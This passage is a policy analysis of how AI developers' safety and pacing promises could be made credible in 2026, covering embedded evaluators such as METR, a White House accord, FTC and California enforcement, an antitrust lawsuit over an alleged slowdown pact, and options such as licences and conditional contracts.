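METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. The company cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly that a redaction went too far, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

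Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to report a breach gives that company's rivals very little assurance.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government and the bank can't choose different ones, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. METR still has some leverage, because rivals would notice if Anthropic asked its team to leave.

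Evaluators could fairly easily check a promise such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Checking a limit on computing power would be more awkward, because Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, and a competitor would most like to see those details. An evaluator could keep them confidential by reporting only whether the company had stayed within the limit. If the same organisation worked inside several companies, it could tell each of them whether the others were complying without revealing their plans.

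The published terms don't give METR that job. They cover risks, incidents and safety practices, and no competitor has a right to a report.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text, under which each company agrees to four layers of control:

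1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

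None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a developer could satisfy all of them and still double the size of its next training run.

The accord is also a weak assurance about safety. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Each company's auditor reports to that company's board, so competitors learn only what the company decides to publish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies have no common auditor or testing method. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both could claim to have kept the accord.

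Officials and companies made the promises more specific on 3 December. By the end of the month, according to CNA (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review its compliance. The dates help because anyone will be able to ask a company in January who its auditor is. But the commitment on the committee meeting is worded loosely enough that a company could hold it in March and still say it had aimed for January.

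The signatories also wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until then, a company that ignores the accord would face legal trouble mainly if it misled someone about it.

### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their decisions.

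Suppose an AI company tells subscribers that independent evaluators check every model before release, but secretly keeps its largest model from them. The FTC could argue that some customers chose the product because of that claim. A statement about future plans is harder to challenge. If a company says it will slow down next year and then changes its mind, the FTC would probably have to show that the company never meant it, or kept advertising the promise after abandoning it. Anthropic announced the change to its pause pledge openly, which makes a claim of deception much weaker.

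The penalties can also arrive late. The FTC often settles a first case with an order against further deception and can impose large fines only if the company breaks that order. Facebook settled charges over broken privacy promises in 2011, and in 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating the resulting order. An AI developer that gained a decisive lead within six months might not care much about a fine eight years later.

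California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, is more direct. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements about compliance. But a company may change its framework, even to weaken it, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Neither false-advertising law nor securities law lets a competitor make a company keep a safety promise. A rival could sue for false advertising if it lost customers because of a false safety claim, but a judge might not treat an essay on a chief executive's personal website as advertising. American law also lets shareholders sue over important false statements in a final prospectus, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for a public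 share offering. But shareholders would sue to recover their losses, and a company that raced ahead might make them richer.

### The antitrust problem

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and triple damages, and hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

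Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his competitors' replies as acceptance. Amodei wrote that certain conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this shows that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

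The plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs' case is weak because saying "Dario is right" doesn't commit Musk to anything. American courts require facts that plausibly point to an agreement, and companies that merely act alike haven't necessarily made one. But this defence makes pacing harder, because the vaguer the companies' promises are, the safer the companies are in court and the less their competitors can rely on them. An agreement with a numerical limit, a start date and inspectors would be far more credible, but it would give the plaintiffs the evidence they lack.

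The law firm Holland & Knight says the outcome would depend on which of two tests a court applied. Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are illegal whatever their effects, including "naked" restrictions, whose only purpose is to limit output. Under the rule of reason, which applies when a restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, judges weigh the restriction's benefits against its harm to competition. The firm thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classes as a naked restriction. It advises that a collective promise to slow capability development will look much worse than a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. That advice is sensible, but a company that sets its own timetable gives its rivals no assurance about speed.

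The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978. A professional society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court struck down the ban and refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

Antitrust enforcers have also challenged agreements to slow innovation. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for allegedly conspiring to delay equipment that reduced smog. The defendants settled without admitting guilt and agreed to stop. AI companies could argue that slowing AI development would make AI safer, whereas delaying smog equipment made the air dirtier, but a court applying the per se rule might never consider that difference.

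American law leaves some room for cooperation. Companies may lobby together for a law that slows all of them, because the Constitution protects their right to petition the government. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. Rivals could use the Act for a joint safety laboratory, but it generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict what members research elsewhere.

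### Four routes to a binding promise

Researchers were already discussing this obstacle in 2023. *Coordinated Pausing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. All of them would study the problem, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

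The paper considered four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails a test. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, make a collective agreement, or hire the same auditor and all pause if any model failed. Alternatively, the law could require tests and pauses. The scheme is less burdensome than a permanent speed limit because nobody stops until a test fails. But a developer that found a danger would cause problems for itself and its competitors, so it would have a reason not to look too hard.

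Companies that wanted a binding agreement in 2026 would have a similar choice.

| Route | Who enforces it | Does it bind unwilling rivals? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust waiver | The companies, through contracts it would allow | No | Only a law can reliably stop private lawsuits |
| Licence conditions | A government agency | Yes, within its jurisdiction | The agency would need new powers |
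| Legislation on pace | Regulators and courts | Yes, within their jurisdiction | Congress and the president must support it |
| Conditional contract | The companies that signed | No | It is probably void without an antitrust exemption |

A waiver from the Justice Department could tell companies that it doesn't plan to challenge an agreement, but their customers could still sue. Congress could grant an exemption that covers private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. To use it, the government would have to find that there is a threat to national defence and no less anticompetitive way to meet it. Amodei's request was also narrow. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him as asking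 for a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", which would not be enough for a binding limit on the speed of development.

Support in Washington is weak. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies fear that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He therefore seems unlikely to declare an emergency over it.

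Licences and legislation largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would obey the government rather than make a deal with its competitors. According to The Decoder, Amodei has called for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration controls which aircraft may fly. An agency could also license developers on condition that they wait before using a new model to build the next one. It could change the waiting period as the technology changed, whereas companies and officials would find a period set by statute harder to relax.

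In November Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and wider pacing. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned.

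*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, objects that such rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle" because only rich companies could afford to comply. This danger is real if every developer needs a licence, but smaller if the rules apply only to companies that train the largest models, which already spend far more on chips than they would on audits.

A conditional contract would deal with the fear of going first, because each company's promise of restraint would take effect only once enough competitors had signed. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for restraining alone, a company had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would restrain itself before it did the same. If it signs a conditional contract, it gets 4 if the rival also signs, and 2 if the rival refuses, because the contract never takes effect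 and both race. If it doesn't sign, it gets 2 either way. Signing therefore can't leave it worse off, however little it trusts its rival.

This works only if the contract is enforceable once it takes effect. If a company could get 5 by racing while its rival held back, it would gain 1 more by cheating than by complying, so deterring it would require an expected loss in court of more than 1. American judges normally award enough to cover the victim's losses, and they refuse to enforce a sum meant purely as punishment. A competitor would struggle to prove how much it lost from another company training a model three months early. An injunction would be more useful, since a judge can sometimes issue one within days, ordering the company to stop.

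Drafters would also have to decide how many companies must sign before the contract takes effect. If a contract among five companies needs only four signatures, each company may hope to be the one that stays out and can race while the others wait. Requiring all five signatures would let any one company block the contract. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the same problem, since it can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force.

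The contract could make antitrust permission one of its conditions, so that no company would have to slow down before an exemption existed. Merging companies similarly sign deals that they will complete only if regulators approve. The AI companies' lawyers might still advise against discussing the terms until the government joined the talks.

A contract between American companies would not bind a Chinese developer, so the signatories would probably want a right to leave if an outsider caught up. They would then have to settle how much notice a departing company must give, as the drafters of an AI treaty would for states. A court could enforce a company's notice period, whereas nobody managed to hold North Korea to the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
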